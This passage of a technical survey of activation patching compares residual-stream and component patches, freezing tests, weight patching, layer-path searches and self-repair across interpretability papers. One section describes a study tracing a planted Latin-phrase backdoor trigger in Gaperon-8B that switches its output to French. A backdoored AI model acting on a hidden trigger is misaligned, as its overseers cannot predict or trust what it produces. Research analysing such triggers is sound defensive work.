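As in the arithmetic study, the combined answer limits where the computation can happen. After the patch, the first prompt's question exists only at the final token and the second prompt's story only at earlier ones, so the model must look up the answer from the final token in the layers after the patch. The sweep gives less support for the paper's other conclusion, that the middle layers process the request at the final token, because a model could produce the same jump by working out the request at the question's own tokens and then copying it to the end.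 Variengien and Winsor suspect that much of the processing happens this way. A sweep of the final token alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but a map covering the question's tokens could help.

The models share a general pattern, but their detailed mechanisms may differ. In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers found attention heads that help with questions about the city only if it has a particular name, such as Cusco. They still used the general pattern to correct errors caused by distracting text, which made models output an irrelevant word. Patching in the request from a single trusted prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410m and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b.

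### A trigger that reaches the final token early

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier transfer. It studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model that switches from English to French after a three-word, nine-token Latin phrase that its developers planted in the training data. The researchers took 100 English prompts ending in this phrase and corrupted the phrase's embeddings with random noise. They then restored the final token's residual stream one layer at a time and measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

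Recovery rises in an S-shaped curve over layers 3 to 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model gathers the trigger at the final token over several layers. When they patch individual attention heads, no head in layers 3 to 6 restores more than about 3%, which fits this account.

As a control, they restored all nine trigger positions together and recovered about 100% from layer 0 onwards. The trigger ends the prompt, so its nine tokens are the only positions that differ between the runs. Restoring all of them is therefore equivalent to patching every position at that layer, which guarantees full recovery. They nevertheless take the result as confirmation that the embeddings contain all the trigger information.

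The layer where the handoff starts also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". Restoring the final token at layer 3 then recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, so the end of the handoff is better established than its start. The authors suggest that noise damages the trigger positions so much that later heads can't finish combining the phrase. They conclude that the curve is steepest at layers 4 and 5 under either method. But if nearly half the effect is recovered by layer 3, the midpoint must come earlier with replacement words than with noise.

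Corrupting the final token removes the preference for French at every layer, almost completely with replacement words and by more than 100% with noise. The paper describes the whole circuit as a pipeline through a single position. This fits the later layers, because corrupting any of the other eight trigger tokens has little effect from layer 28 onward. It doesn't fit the first few layers, because under noise a clean final token at layer 3 restores almost none of the preference. The prediction still depends on the other trigger tokens at that point. The final position also contains the last token of the trigger and produces the prediction, so corrupting it would do damage even if the model used several routes.

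### Learning a rule from several examples

In the tasks so far, the relevant difference between the prompts is in one word or phrase. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a task where the difference is in several places. Gemma-2 9B, a 42-layer model from Google, is given sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and should continue "3+3=" with 7. The comparison prompt contains ordinary sums, so its answer is 6. The two prompts differ at the answer in every example.

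The researchers averaged patching results over 100 prompts with four examples each, copying states from the ordinary-addition run into the off-by-one run. This is noising if the off-by-one prompt counts as clean. The residual map shows information moving from the examples to the last equals sign. To identify the layers involved, the researchers used maps of attention outputs, which highlight layers 35 and 38 at the examples' answers and layers 32, 36 and 39 at the last equals sign.

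This map is weaker evidence than the maps for the other tasks. With four examples, the model gives the off-by-one answer only 33% of the time, compared with 86% with sixteen. Noising may also understate the role of each example, because corrupting the state at one answer leaves three other examples of the rule intact. Ye and colleagues used the map only for orientation and based their account on patching attention heads. They identified six heads in layers 25 to 39 that, at the last equals sign, read the example answers. When they replaced the outputs of these heads in prompts with sixteen examples, the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

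### Tokens where information stops on the way

If information passes through an intermediate token, the patching effect in that token's column of the map should rise from zero and then fall back to zero across the layers. It starts at zero because the token is the same in both prompts, and it ends at zero because after the last layer no attention remains to move the information to the final position.

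The options in the goal prompts show this pattern, with effects in layers 12 to 26. The marker tokens in *Deneb-Vritra* may be another case, as they take in information about the names in layers 13 to 16. In both cases, the intermediate tokens have a clear role in the task, because the options are the possible answers and the markers help link names to descriptions. The indirect object map shows no such intermediate token between the second mention of the subject and the final token.

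Punctuation and formatting tokens could serve the same purpose, since they carry little meaning of their own and follow the text they would summarise. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* offers some evidence from the four tokens between the user's message and the model's reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn and the word "assistant". The researchers projected the model's states at these tokens onto the directions in which they vary most. States that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the first token but were clearly separate by the fourth. The researchers conclude that the model turns the time horizon into a choice across these four tokens.

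These plots show what each token contains, but not whether later tokens use it. All four tokens can attend directly to the user's message, so the fourth could separate the choices without using anything from the first three. Patching the tokens one at a time would show whether any of them affects the output. To test whether information passes through one of them, a researcher could restore the source token while holding that intermediate token at its corrupted values. If all the information passes through that token, restoring the source should no longer recover the original output.

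### How the layers compare

The layers in the table are counted from 0. For request-patching, they are the layers where the effect is strongest.

| Task and model | What the final token receives | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language trigger, Gaperon-8B | Signal to switch language | 3–7 of 32 | 9–22% |
| Weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B | The number | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B | The day, and then the result | About 18 of 32 | 56% |
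| Retrieval, Pythia-2.8b | The question | 15–16 of 32 | 47–50% |
| Retrieval, Llama 2 70B | The question | 39–43 of 80 | 49–54% |
| Goals, Qwen3-4B | Information about the goal | 20–27 of 36 | 56–75% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Which name is the subject | 7–8 of 12 | 58–67% |
| Off-by-one addition, Gemma-2 9B (from head patches) | The rule "add one" | 25–39 of 42 | 60–93% |

Most of these transfers happen around the middle of the model or somewhat later, but the trigger is an exception. Differences between rows are hard to explain because the model, task and method all change together. Comparisons within one model are more reliable. Variengien and Winsor found that the question's effect peaks earlier in simple pattern-matching tasks than in the others, which fits the idea that easier processing finishes sooner. In Llama 2 70B, however, all tasks fall within the same five layers.

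A more specific pattern is that information about what to do arrives before information about what to do it to. The number of days arrives before the day, and the question arrives before the answer from the story. Word order doesn't explain this, because the number arrives first both in the weekday prompts, which mention it first, and in the hour prompts, which give the current time first. Request-patching also works whether the question comes before or after the story. The other studies can't test this pattern because their prompts differ in only one relevant respect.

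The apparent speed of a handoff is even less comparable, because the two results use different metrics. In Pythia-2.8b, the question seems to arrive in a single layer, as measured by the number of correct answers. In Qwen3-4B, information about the goal takes about eight layers, as measured by logit differences. The model changes its answer on the goal prompts when recovery is about 0.5, which the average reaches at layer 24. If the researchers had counted answers there too, much of the gradual rise between layers 20 and 27 could have appeared as a jump around layer 24. The average curve also can't show whether recovery rises gradually on every pair or jumps at a different layer on each. Distinguishing these would require the curves for individual pairs.

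## Residual maps compared with patches of component outputs

Sweeps over many prompts show the layers at which information moves between tokens, but not which attention layer, head or MLP produced that information. Researchers identify the source by patching component outputs, the vectors that individual parts of the model add to the residual stream. The two kinds of patch often give different results on the same task, mainly because a residual stream patch replaces a whole sum, while a component patch replaces a single term of it.

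### A sum and its terms

Patching a cell changes every term in the stream at once, from the embedding to the latest MLP output. Patching only the MLP output of layer k changes one. If h′ is the corrupted stream and Δ again means the clean value minus the corrupted value, the stream that leaves that layer is

$$h'(k,i) + \Delta m(k,i)$$

After ten layers, the residual stream is the sum of 21 terms, which are the embedding, ten attention outputs and ten MLP outputs. Patching the residual stream at that point makes all 21 terms clean, while patching only the tenth MLP's output makes that term clean and leaves the other 20 corrupted.

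The effects of patching each term separately need not add up to the effect of patching the cell. Later components respond to a patched term, so the effects of two patches can both include the same piece of information. In the three-layer toy model, where one MLP looks up the city and two attention layers copy it, the component patches score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2.

Terms can also have opposing effects. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies models that choose which external tool to call. The researchers replaced one attention or MLP output in a clean run with its corrupted counterpart and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the corrupted prompt's tool. Replacing the last layer's MLP output moved the preference away from that tool. In both models they tested, this MLP lowers the score of whichever tool the model is about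 to name, so its corrupted output lowers the score of the corrupted prompt's tool. A residual map doesn't show this effect separately, because the final cell after the last layer includes both the opposing term and the terms that outweigh it, and its recovery is always 1.

In the first layer, a single component's output can be nearly the same as the whole residual stream. Patching a first-layer component of a Qwen model at the tokens of the user's request replaced almost the whole representation of the request, so *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* treats those scores as upper bounds on what the component itself contributes.

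### Changes between rows come from attention

Comparing neighbouring rows of a residual map can show where attention acts, but never where MLPs act. An MLP processes each position separately, so if its input at a position is clean, its output there is clean too. Patching the residual stream at that position just before the MLP therefore gives the same run as patching it just after.

Any change from one row to the next must come from attention, which can act in two ways. Let B be the recovery after patching both the cell that enters layer l at position i and the attention output that layer l adds there. Then

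$$R(l,i) - R(l-1,i) = \left[B - R(l-1,i)\right] - \left[B - R(l,i)\right]$$

The first bracket is the value of the information that position i receives from other positions in layer l. The second is the value of the information that later positions receive from i in the same layer. When there is a single source token, the first bracket is zero at that token because the tokens before it are the same in both runs. The second is zero at the final token because no tokens follow it. At positions in between, the two can cancel, so a column may stay flat across a layer even though information both enters and leaves the position there.

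A step in the map therefore narrows the search to one layer's attention, without naming the head.

### The factual recall study

Meng and colleagues made residual maps widely known in a study that also used component patches. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts about people, places and companies. They had the model continue prompts built from known facts, kept the texts in which it named the right answer before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of them. One of their example prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

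On these prompts, the model gave the right token an average probability of 27.0%. The researchers added noise to the embeddings of every token in the subject's name, using ten random noise samples per text, which lowered the probability to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations in the corrupted run and measured how many percentage points this recovered.

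| What they restored | Layers restored | Position | Peak effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1 (layer 15) | Last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs | 10 (centred on 17) | Last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | 10 | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs | 10 (centred on 32) | Final token | About 8.0 | 43% |

Of the first three effects, only the residual one came from restoring a single layer, according to the paper's appendix. Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time. A reader could easily miss this difference because the main text gives the three effects side by side.

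This makes 8.7 and 6.6 hard to compare. With layers counted from 0, the cell at layer 15 is the sum of 33 terms. The MLP window covers layers 13 to 22, so only three of its ten outputs are among those terms. The other seven come from later layers, which a residual patch doesn't set directly; they are computed from the patched residual. The ratio of 6.6 to 8.7 therefore doesn't show that MLPs supply three quarters of what the cell contains.

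The contrast between 6.6 and 1.6 is sounder because both figures come from ten-layer windows at the same token. It is good evidence that MLP outputs matter more than attention outputs there, at least when the subject is corrupted with noise. Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP peak is much weaker when the subject is swapped for another one instead.

The paper's appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after the best single-state patch, which implies an effect of about 6.5 points instead of the 8.7 in the main text. It gives the same 15.0% for the MLP windows, where it does match the main text, so the single-state figure may be an error.

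Averaging over 1,000 facts also hides differences between them. When the researchers chose the best MLP window separately for each text, patching it raised the average probability to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Picking the best of many scores exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the gap between 15.0% and 23.6% suggests that the layers and tokens that matter most differ from fact to fact.

### Why the peak is in the middle layers

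Meng and colleagues called the strong effect at the final token unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction from there. They considered the peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject to be the new discovery. This peak does not establish where the model looks up the fact, because the way they corrupted the prompts would produce a middle-layer peak even if the lookup took place elsewhere.

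If the noise affected only one token, that token would be an ordinary source position. Its column would start at the full effect and decline as information moved from it to later tokens. It could rise only if some of that information counted against the right answer.

GPT-2 XL splits "Space Needle" into three tokens, "Space", "Need" and "le". When all three are noised, restoring the clean embedding of "le" supplies only the end of a word, and attention at "le" still brings in noise from the other two. Restoring the clean vector at "le" in a middle layer has a much larger effect, because attention in the clean run has already added information from "Space" and "Need" to it. The effect fades in later layers, because attention has already moved the information needed from "le" to the prompt's final token.

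The values in the column therefore rise as attention combines the parts of the name at the last subject token, and fall as attention copies information from that token to others, so the shape of the column doesn't show where an MLP retrieves "Seattle".

The exceptions that Meng and colleagues show fit this account. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died, and "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player". In these names, an early token is enough to determine the answer, or at least the model's guess, so the model doesn't need to combine information from the other tokens at the name's last token.

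### Freezing the later MLPs

To test whether MLPs do essential work at the subject, Meng and colleagues changed the patching experiment:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every MLP output at the chosen subject token.
2. Run it again and restore the clean residual stream at that token in layer l.
3. In the layers after l, hold the MLP outputs at that token at their stored, corrupted values. Attention can still respond to the clean state.
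4. Compare the effect with that of the same patch without the freezing.

Without freezing, the later MLPs at that token receive the clean state and compute from it. With freezing, they can't. At a later layer n, the stream at the token is approximately

$$h(n,i) - \sum_{k=l+1}^{n} \Delta m(k,i)$$

Compared with a clean stream, the approximation lacks the clean contributions of the MLPs after layer l, but it keeps the contributions of earlier MLPs because they were already part of the restored sum. It leaves out differences in what attention adds.

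When the later MLPs were frozen, clean states patched into the lowest layers lost their effect, while those patched into higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean representation of the subject's name at a low layer is not enough by itself, because the effect also depends on what the later MLPs at that token compute from it. By the higher layers, the residual stream already contains the MLPs' contribution. The necessary MLP computation is largely done by the layers where the frozen and ordinary results converge.

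The plain residual map can't show this because the later MLPs recompute their outputs from any clean state that is patched in. Freezing those MLPs prevents this, so it would also distinguish the two toy models that have identical residual maps. If the MLP at the source token looks up the city, freezing it reduces recovery from 1 to 0 when the patch is applied before that MLP. If the lookup happens at the final token, freezing the MLPs at the source token doesn't change recovery.

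The result points to a range of layers rather than a single one, because the procedure freezes all the later MLPs at once. MLPs may also do more at these tokens than recall facts, such as combining the pieces of a name into a representation of one entity, and freezing would block that too. Some of the lost effect could also be interference, because the frozen outputs come from a noisy run and a patch at a low layer has more of them added on top of it than one at a high layer. Some individual facts don't follow the pattern. In one example, the last subject token has only a weak effect and no other token in the name dominates.

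Meng and colleagues repeated the test with attention frozen instead and saw no similar transition, which they took as support for a special role of the MLPs. However, the test is a poor way to detect what attention does at the last subject token. The other tokens of the name are still noisy after the patch, so attention brings in corrupted information from them whether or not it is frozen. Freezing it therefore has little effect, even if the model depends on attention to assemble the name in an ordinary run.

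From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the final token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. They then tested this by editing weights, which provides a different kind of evidence from patching.

### The same tests on newer models

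The freezing test became a standard tool. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats all the experiments on Gemma-2-2B, again patching either one residual state or a window of ten component outputs. The gap between freezing the MLPs and freezing attention is largest in layers 3 to 10. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar early MLP site, though with a weaker peak, in language models that fill in masked words using bidirectional attention.

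In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found a case where restoring and freezing give conflicting results. They tested 17 models on 100 facts each. In most of the GPT-2 and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. But when they corrupted the attention layer that had seemed most important, the effect hardly fell.

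| Model | Drop after corrupting attention | Drop after corrupting the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues suspected that the freezing test misses attention's contribution because information can take other routes around a blocked layer. They therefore tried a third test, setting the attention or MLP updates at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers and counting how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens related to the subject. In Qwen, blocking the early attention layers substantially reduced this count, and they concluded that these layers store many of the facts.

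The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that early attention gathers the tokens of the name. Restoring its clean output would then supply the missing tokens, which would explain the large effect. Freezing it would remove little while those tokens are noisy. Blocking it in an ordinary run would leave the last token with only part of the name, so the model would produce fewer related words. None of the three tests distinguishes storing a fact from assembling the name that leads to it. Comparing single-token subjects with multi-token ones would help. Choe and colleagues list differences in how the models tokenize names among the possible causes.

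### A head that depends on the rest of the stream

A component patch can also fail because the patched term's effect depends on the other terms. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* describes this problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". In the corrupted prompt, 12 replaces 99, so the answer changes from 99 to 61.

A successful patch makes the model answer 12, which is neither of the two right answers. The patch makes the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the model then takes that number's value from the corrupted prompt. The researchers patched the last token of the second number in 400 pairs and counted how often this happened.

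| Patch at the second number | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole stream leaving layer 13 | 0% |
| Whole stream leaving layer 14 | 82.5% |
| One direction in the layer 13 stream | 0% |
| One direction in the output of head 14 in layer 14 | 46.0% |
| Both directions together | 67.5% |

The jump between the two whole-stream patches must come from attention in layer 14, which brings in information about the first number. Patching individual heads then identified head 14, which attends to the first number whatever its value.

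In these head patches, the researchers also restored the layer 13 stream at the same position, in full for prompts with three numbers and along one direction for prompts with two. Their reason was that a single head's output has almost no effect when it enters a corrupted stream. They used the result of restoring the stream alone as the baseline, so a head's score is

$$R(\{\text{stream}, \text{head}\}) - R(\{\text{stream}\})$$

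This measures what the head adds to a clean residual stream, whereas an ordinary component patch measures what it adds to a corrupted one.

The table shows that the rule has exceptions, since patching one direction of head 14's output succeeds by itself in 46% of pairs. The researchers trained this direction to change the answer, so patching it may work better than copying the head's whole output. The stream still makes a difference here, because also patching its layer 13 direction raises success by 21.5 points, although patching that direction alone achieves nothing.

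This happens because, in the next step of the computation, MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the two numbers by reading the stream, which now includes head 14's output. Many of the layer 14 neurons respond only when the numbers fall within certain ranges, so one number's contribution can have a large effect or none, depending on what the stream contains about the other. The researchers confirmed the role of these MLPs with a version of the freezing test, in which they patched the directions for both numbers while holding sets of neurons at their unpatched values. Freezing 12 neurons, six in each layer, greatly reduced the success of the patch.

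Replacing the whole sum has the opposite problem, because it also copies information that the experiment isn't studying. When the second number differs between the prompts, patching its whole layer 13 cell gives the expected first digit in 98% of pairs, but the expected whole number in only 11.5%. In one example, the clean prompt has 55 and 70 and the corrupted prompt has 55 and 33. The patch should produce 33, but the model outputs 30, taking the second digit from 70. The cell evidently carries the last digit as well as the size of the number. Patching only along the single direction that encodes size gives the expected whole number in 78.5% of pairs.

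The study shows that these components are sufficient to change the answer but does not claim that they are necessary, since the model might have other ways to compare numbers.

A component's output is often itself a sum. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, moves from patching whole layers to patching single heads. In mixture-of-experts models, the MLP consists of many separate networks called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. If patching the whole block restores a fact, we still don't know which expert supplied it. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore first patches whole blocks to find the layer, then patches the estimated contributions of individual experts in that layer to test whether a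 single expert accounts for the recovery or only the selected group together does.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Even a small component's clean activation depends on the layers before it, so Sun and colleagues copy weights instead. They take the weights of a head or neuron from a model trained further to follow instructions and copy them into the base model, giving both models the same prompt. The head or neuron still receives the base model's inputs, so any improvement must come from its new weights.

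Instruction following affects a whole response, so the researchers needed a measure other than the logit of one token. They averaged the difference that an instruction makes to the trained model's residual stream, which gives a direction associated with following it. Adding this direction to the base model at different layers showed where it best restored the behaviour. At that layer, they measure F, the cosine similarity between the model's state and the direction. The score for component c is

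$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with weights of } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

This is recovery with two models instead of two prompts. For comparison, the researchers copied activations from the trained model to the base model on the same prompt and scored them the same way.

The main example is an instruction to answer in English capital letters, tested on Llama-3.2-3B. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching favoured neurons in early layers, and the two lists had little in common. Further tests suggested different roles:

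- Removing a few of the heads that activation patching had ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but copying only those heads' weights into the base model restored little. The heads seem to be necessary for passing on a signal that they don't create.
- Removing the neurons that weight patching had ranked highest did more damage, and copying their weights restored much more of the behaviour.
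- The researchers traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads from activation patching. For an average head, about 35% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list. For the best-matching head, it was about 54%. (These figures are averages over six kinds of instruction.)

The overlap supports the idea that early neurons produce the signal and middle heads collect it. Similar figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B make it less likely that the result is specific to one model.

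Testing every neuron with exact patching took about 25 hours for the 3B model and about 20 days for the 13B model. A gradient estimate takes less than half a minute, but it becomes less reliable as models grow. The two methods' top 1,000 neurons overlap by 80% in the 3B model and 49% in the 13B model.

Weight patching can only detect differences between the two models, which is narrower than its aim of finding the source of a behaviour. A neuron that is essential to the behaviour scores exactly 0 if further training left its weights unchanged. A task such as factual recall in a single model has no natural second model to compare with. Sun and colleagues also note that the result depends on the size of the units they swap, and that they could extract a reliable direction for only six of the instruction types in their benchmark.

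The method may also favour early components. A late neuron's new weights might respond to a signal that only the trained model produces. Copying that neuron alone into the base model would then have little effect, even if its weights are essential to the trained model's behaviour. An early neuron has fewer such dependencies. This is the same problem as with the single head in a corrupted stream, and it could explain part of the shift towards early layers.

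### When "residual stream" means an attention output

All these comparisons depend on knowing what a study patched, and papers do not always use the terms consistently. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They corrupted the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the part of each model that generates movements. The abstract describes this as patching the residual stream, but according to the methods section, they patched directly after the output projection of self-attention to isolate each layer's attention output. In the notation used here, they patched the single term a(l, i), not h(l, i).

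The meaning of a heatmap depends on whether it shows patches of the residual stream or of attention outputs. In GR00T N1.7, the effect rises and falls in a regular pattern from layer to layer, which Wulff and Cangelosi link to the layers through which the instruction enters. On a map of attention outputs, this pattern means that some layers add more relevant information than others. It would be puzzling on a residual map, because the information would have to keep losing and regaining its influence. The effect also weakens in GR00T's later layers. On a residual map, this would suggest that the instruction no longer influences the movement from those positions. For attention outputs, it means only that late attention layers add little new information, while the earlier additions may still be in the stream and in use.

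Restoring the residual stream after the last layer, at all the positions that feed the output, guarantees a recovery of 1. Restoring the last attention output at those positions will usually give much less, so readers can use this value to tell which quantity an experiment patched. Earlier rows are a less reliable check in models like these, because the instruction can enter again at later layers and bypass the patch.

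The name of the place in the code where a patch is applied doesn't always show which kind of patch it is, either. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* patches the stream before the MLP by changing only the attention output, but it sets that output to whatever gives the whole sum its clean value, so the patch is a residual patch.

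## Patching many cells together: redundancy and minimal sets of layers

When an experimenter restores one cell at an entity's name, every later layer at that token computes from the clean vector. The score doesn't show how much of this later processing is necessary for the answer, or whether the model could have reached the answer through other layers. Answering either question requires patching several cells in the same run.

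The cells can share a row or a column of the map. *Represented but misread* (2026) groups positions within a row. It copies states between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it while both process the same text. At layers 6 to 10, the positions of the instruction before the text carried over 34% to 48% of the difference between the two models, about as much as the positions after the text. From layer 14 onwards, only the positions after the text mattered. (Patching a whole row doesn't guarantee full recovery here, because the later layers of the two models have different weights.)

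### Locking and isolating

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg group cells within a column. They ask which layers must process an entity's name before the model can state a particular fact about it. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they chose 2,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". A second prompt names Bill Gates instead, which changes the answer to "English" but keeps the number of tokens the same. Every patch covers all the tokens of the name.

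Their first operation, locking, holds the name's state fixed from one layer upwards. With e for the name's tokens,

$$h(n,e) \leftarrow h(l,e) \quad \text{for all } n > l$$

The researchers use only the Merkel prompt. They lock the name's state so that later layers can no longer change it, but later tokens can still read it. They lock it first at the embeddings, then at the output of each layer in turn, until they find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". The name needs no more processing after this sufficient layer. Meng and colleagues' freezing test had a similar purpose, but it kept adding corrupted MLP outputs to the name's state, whereas locking adds nothing.

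The second operation, isolating, tests whether a chosen set of layers can do the processing without the others. For layers 4 and 8, it works as follows:

1. Run the Gates prompt and store the states at the name's tokens.
2. Run the Merkel prompt, but give the layers below 4 the Gates states at those tokens.
3. Give layer 4 the embedding of "Angela Merkel".
4. Give layers 5 to 7 the Gates states again.
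5. Give layer 8 the output that layer 4 has just computed.
6. Let the layers after 8 run normally.

If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Those layers didn't process Merkel's name, and later tokens could only get information about Gates from them.

A greedy search then builds a minimal path, a set of layers in which every layer is necessary. It starts at the embedding and makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In the paper's example, the sufficient layer is 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead, and from there it can jump to layer 8. At every step, the answer has to be right both with and without locking the name at the sufficient layer. The search ends when it reaches that layer or when locking the latest output is enough. To find an alternative path, the researchers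 repeat the search without the sufficient layer as an upper limit, so it can jump to deeper layers.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average sufficient layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the minimal path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Minimal paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
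| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The path lengths count the embedding as a step, and the layer numbers start at 0. Without the embedding, Llama's average path uses 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to the sufficient one, and Qwen's uses 7.0 of 9.0. Two thirds of Llama's paths skip no layers, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better than Llama's.

For most facts, no single layer turns the name into a state from which the model can answer. A layer on a path may be necessary without storing part of the fact, because it combines the tokens of the name or puts the state into a form that the next layer can use.

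The alternative paths show that the model has more than one way to do this processing. For about a third of the facts in each model, the beginning of the minimal path also worked with the end of the alternative one. There are probably more paths than the researchers found, because a greedy search doesn't try every combination and they ran it with only two upper limits.

Hochman and colleagues doubt, however, that models use the deeper paths in ordinary runs. These paths could be remnants of training. The search also gives layers inputs they don't normally receive, such as an embedding at layer 10, so its success shows what those layers can do rather than what they usually do.

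The depth of the alternative paths also depends partly on the method. In a second version of the experiment, the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead of the Gates states. The minimal paths hardly changed, at 5.88 steps in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen. The alternative paths stayed about the same length but ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen.

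### Why the finished state is often not enough

The researchers then tested whether the state from the end of each minimal path could supply the fact by itself. The table gives the share of facts for which the model no longer produced the right answer.

| States at the name's tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal path as usual, then the other entity in all later layers | 99.5% | 99.4% |
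| Other entity in the earlier layers, finished state in all later layers | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Finished state in the path's own layers and all later layers, other entity in the skipped layers | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Finished state in every layer | 37.0% | 62.7% |

The near-total failure in the first row shows that later tokens still need to read from the name after the sufficient layer. The second row is more surprising, because locking the same state had worked for every fact. Locking leaves the earlier layers clean, while this test fills them with another entity's states. Later tokens must therefore also read important information from the name before its state is finished.

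They may need correct information from those layers, or information about the wrong entity may interfere with them. Patching the finished state into every layer removes the wrong entity, but the model still often fails, so interference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This test is also imperfect, because the earliest layers receive a vector unlike their normal input.

The researchers also tested whether each layer on a path had to pass clean information from the name to later tokens. They gave the layer the other entity's state as input but restored its clean output. Processing at the name could continue as before, but later tokens that attended to the name in that layer read the wrong entity's state. In 50% of Llama's minimal paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass on clean information. In about 15% of paths, this was necessary as early as layer 0. Attention in layer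 0 reads only embeddings, so the later tokens must have taken in part of the name itself, before the model could have looked up any fact about it.

Given these results, a bright cell is evidence that the answer depends on a step there, but the information needed for the answer can be spread over several layers. For example, high recovery at "Merkel" after layer 8 in a one-cell sweep doesn't show that the vector there holds the fact that her mother tongue is German. An ordinary patch lets the following layers process that vector further, and later tokens combine information from it with information from the name's earlier layers. For about half of the facts, the finished state doesn't give the right answer when the states at earlier layers come from someone else's name.

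The failure rates and a heatmap also use different measures. A patch that raises "German" from an unlikely answer to second place counts as a failure here, but it would get a partial recovery score. A cell can therefore be bright on the heatmap even for facts that fail this test.

### Self-repair

Redundancy also affects experiments that corrupt parts of a model. In self-repair, later components change their outputs and partly compensate for a disrupted one. Wang and colleagues found an early example in GPT-2 Small. After they removed the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads took over some of the copying. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads.

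In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

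Self-repair also occurs in factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters, replacing the output of one attention layer at the final token with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a possible cause of backup behaviour.

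To measure the compensation, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the removed head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to that logit without passing through later components:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

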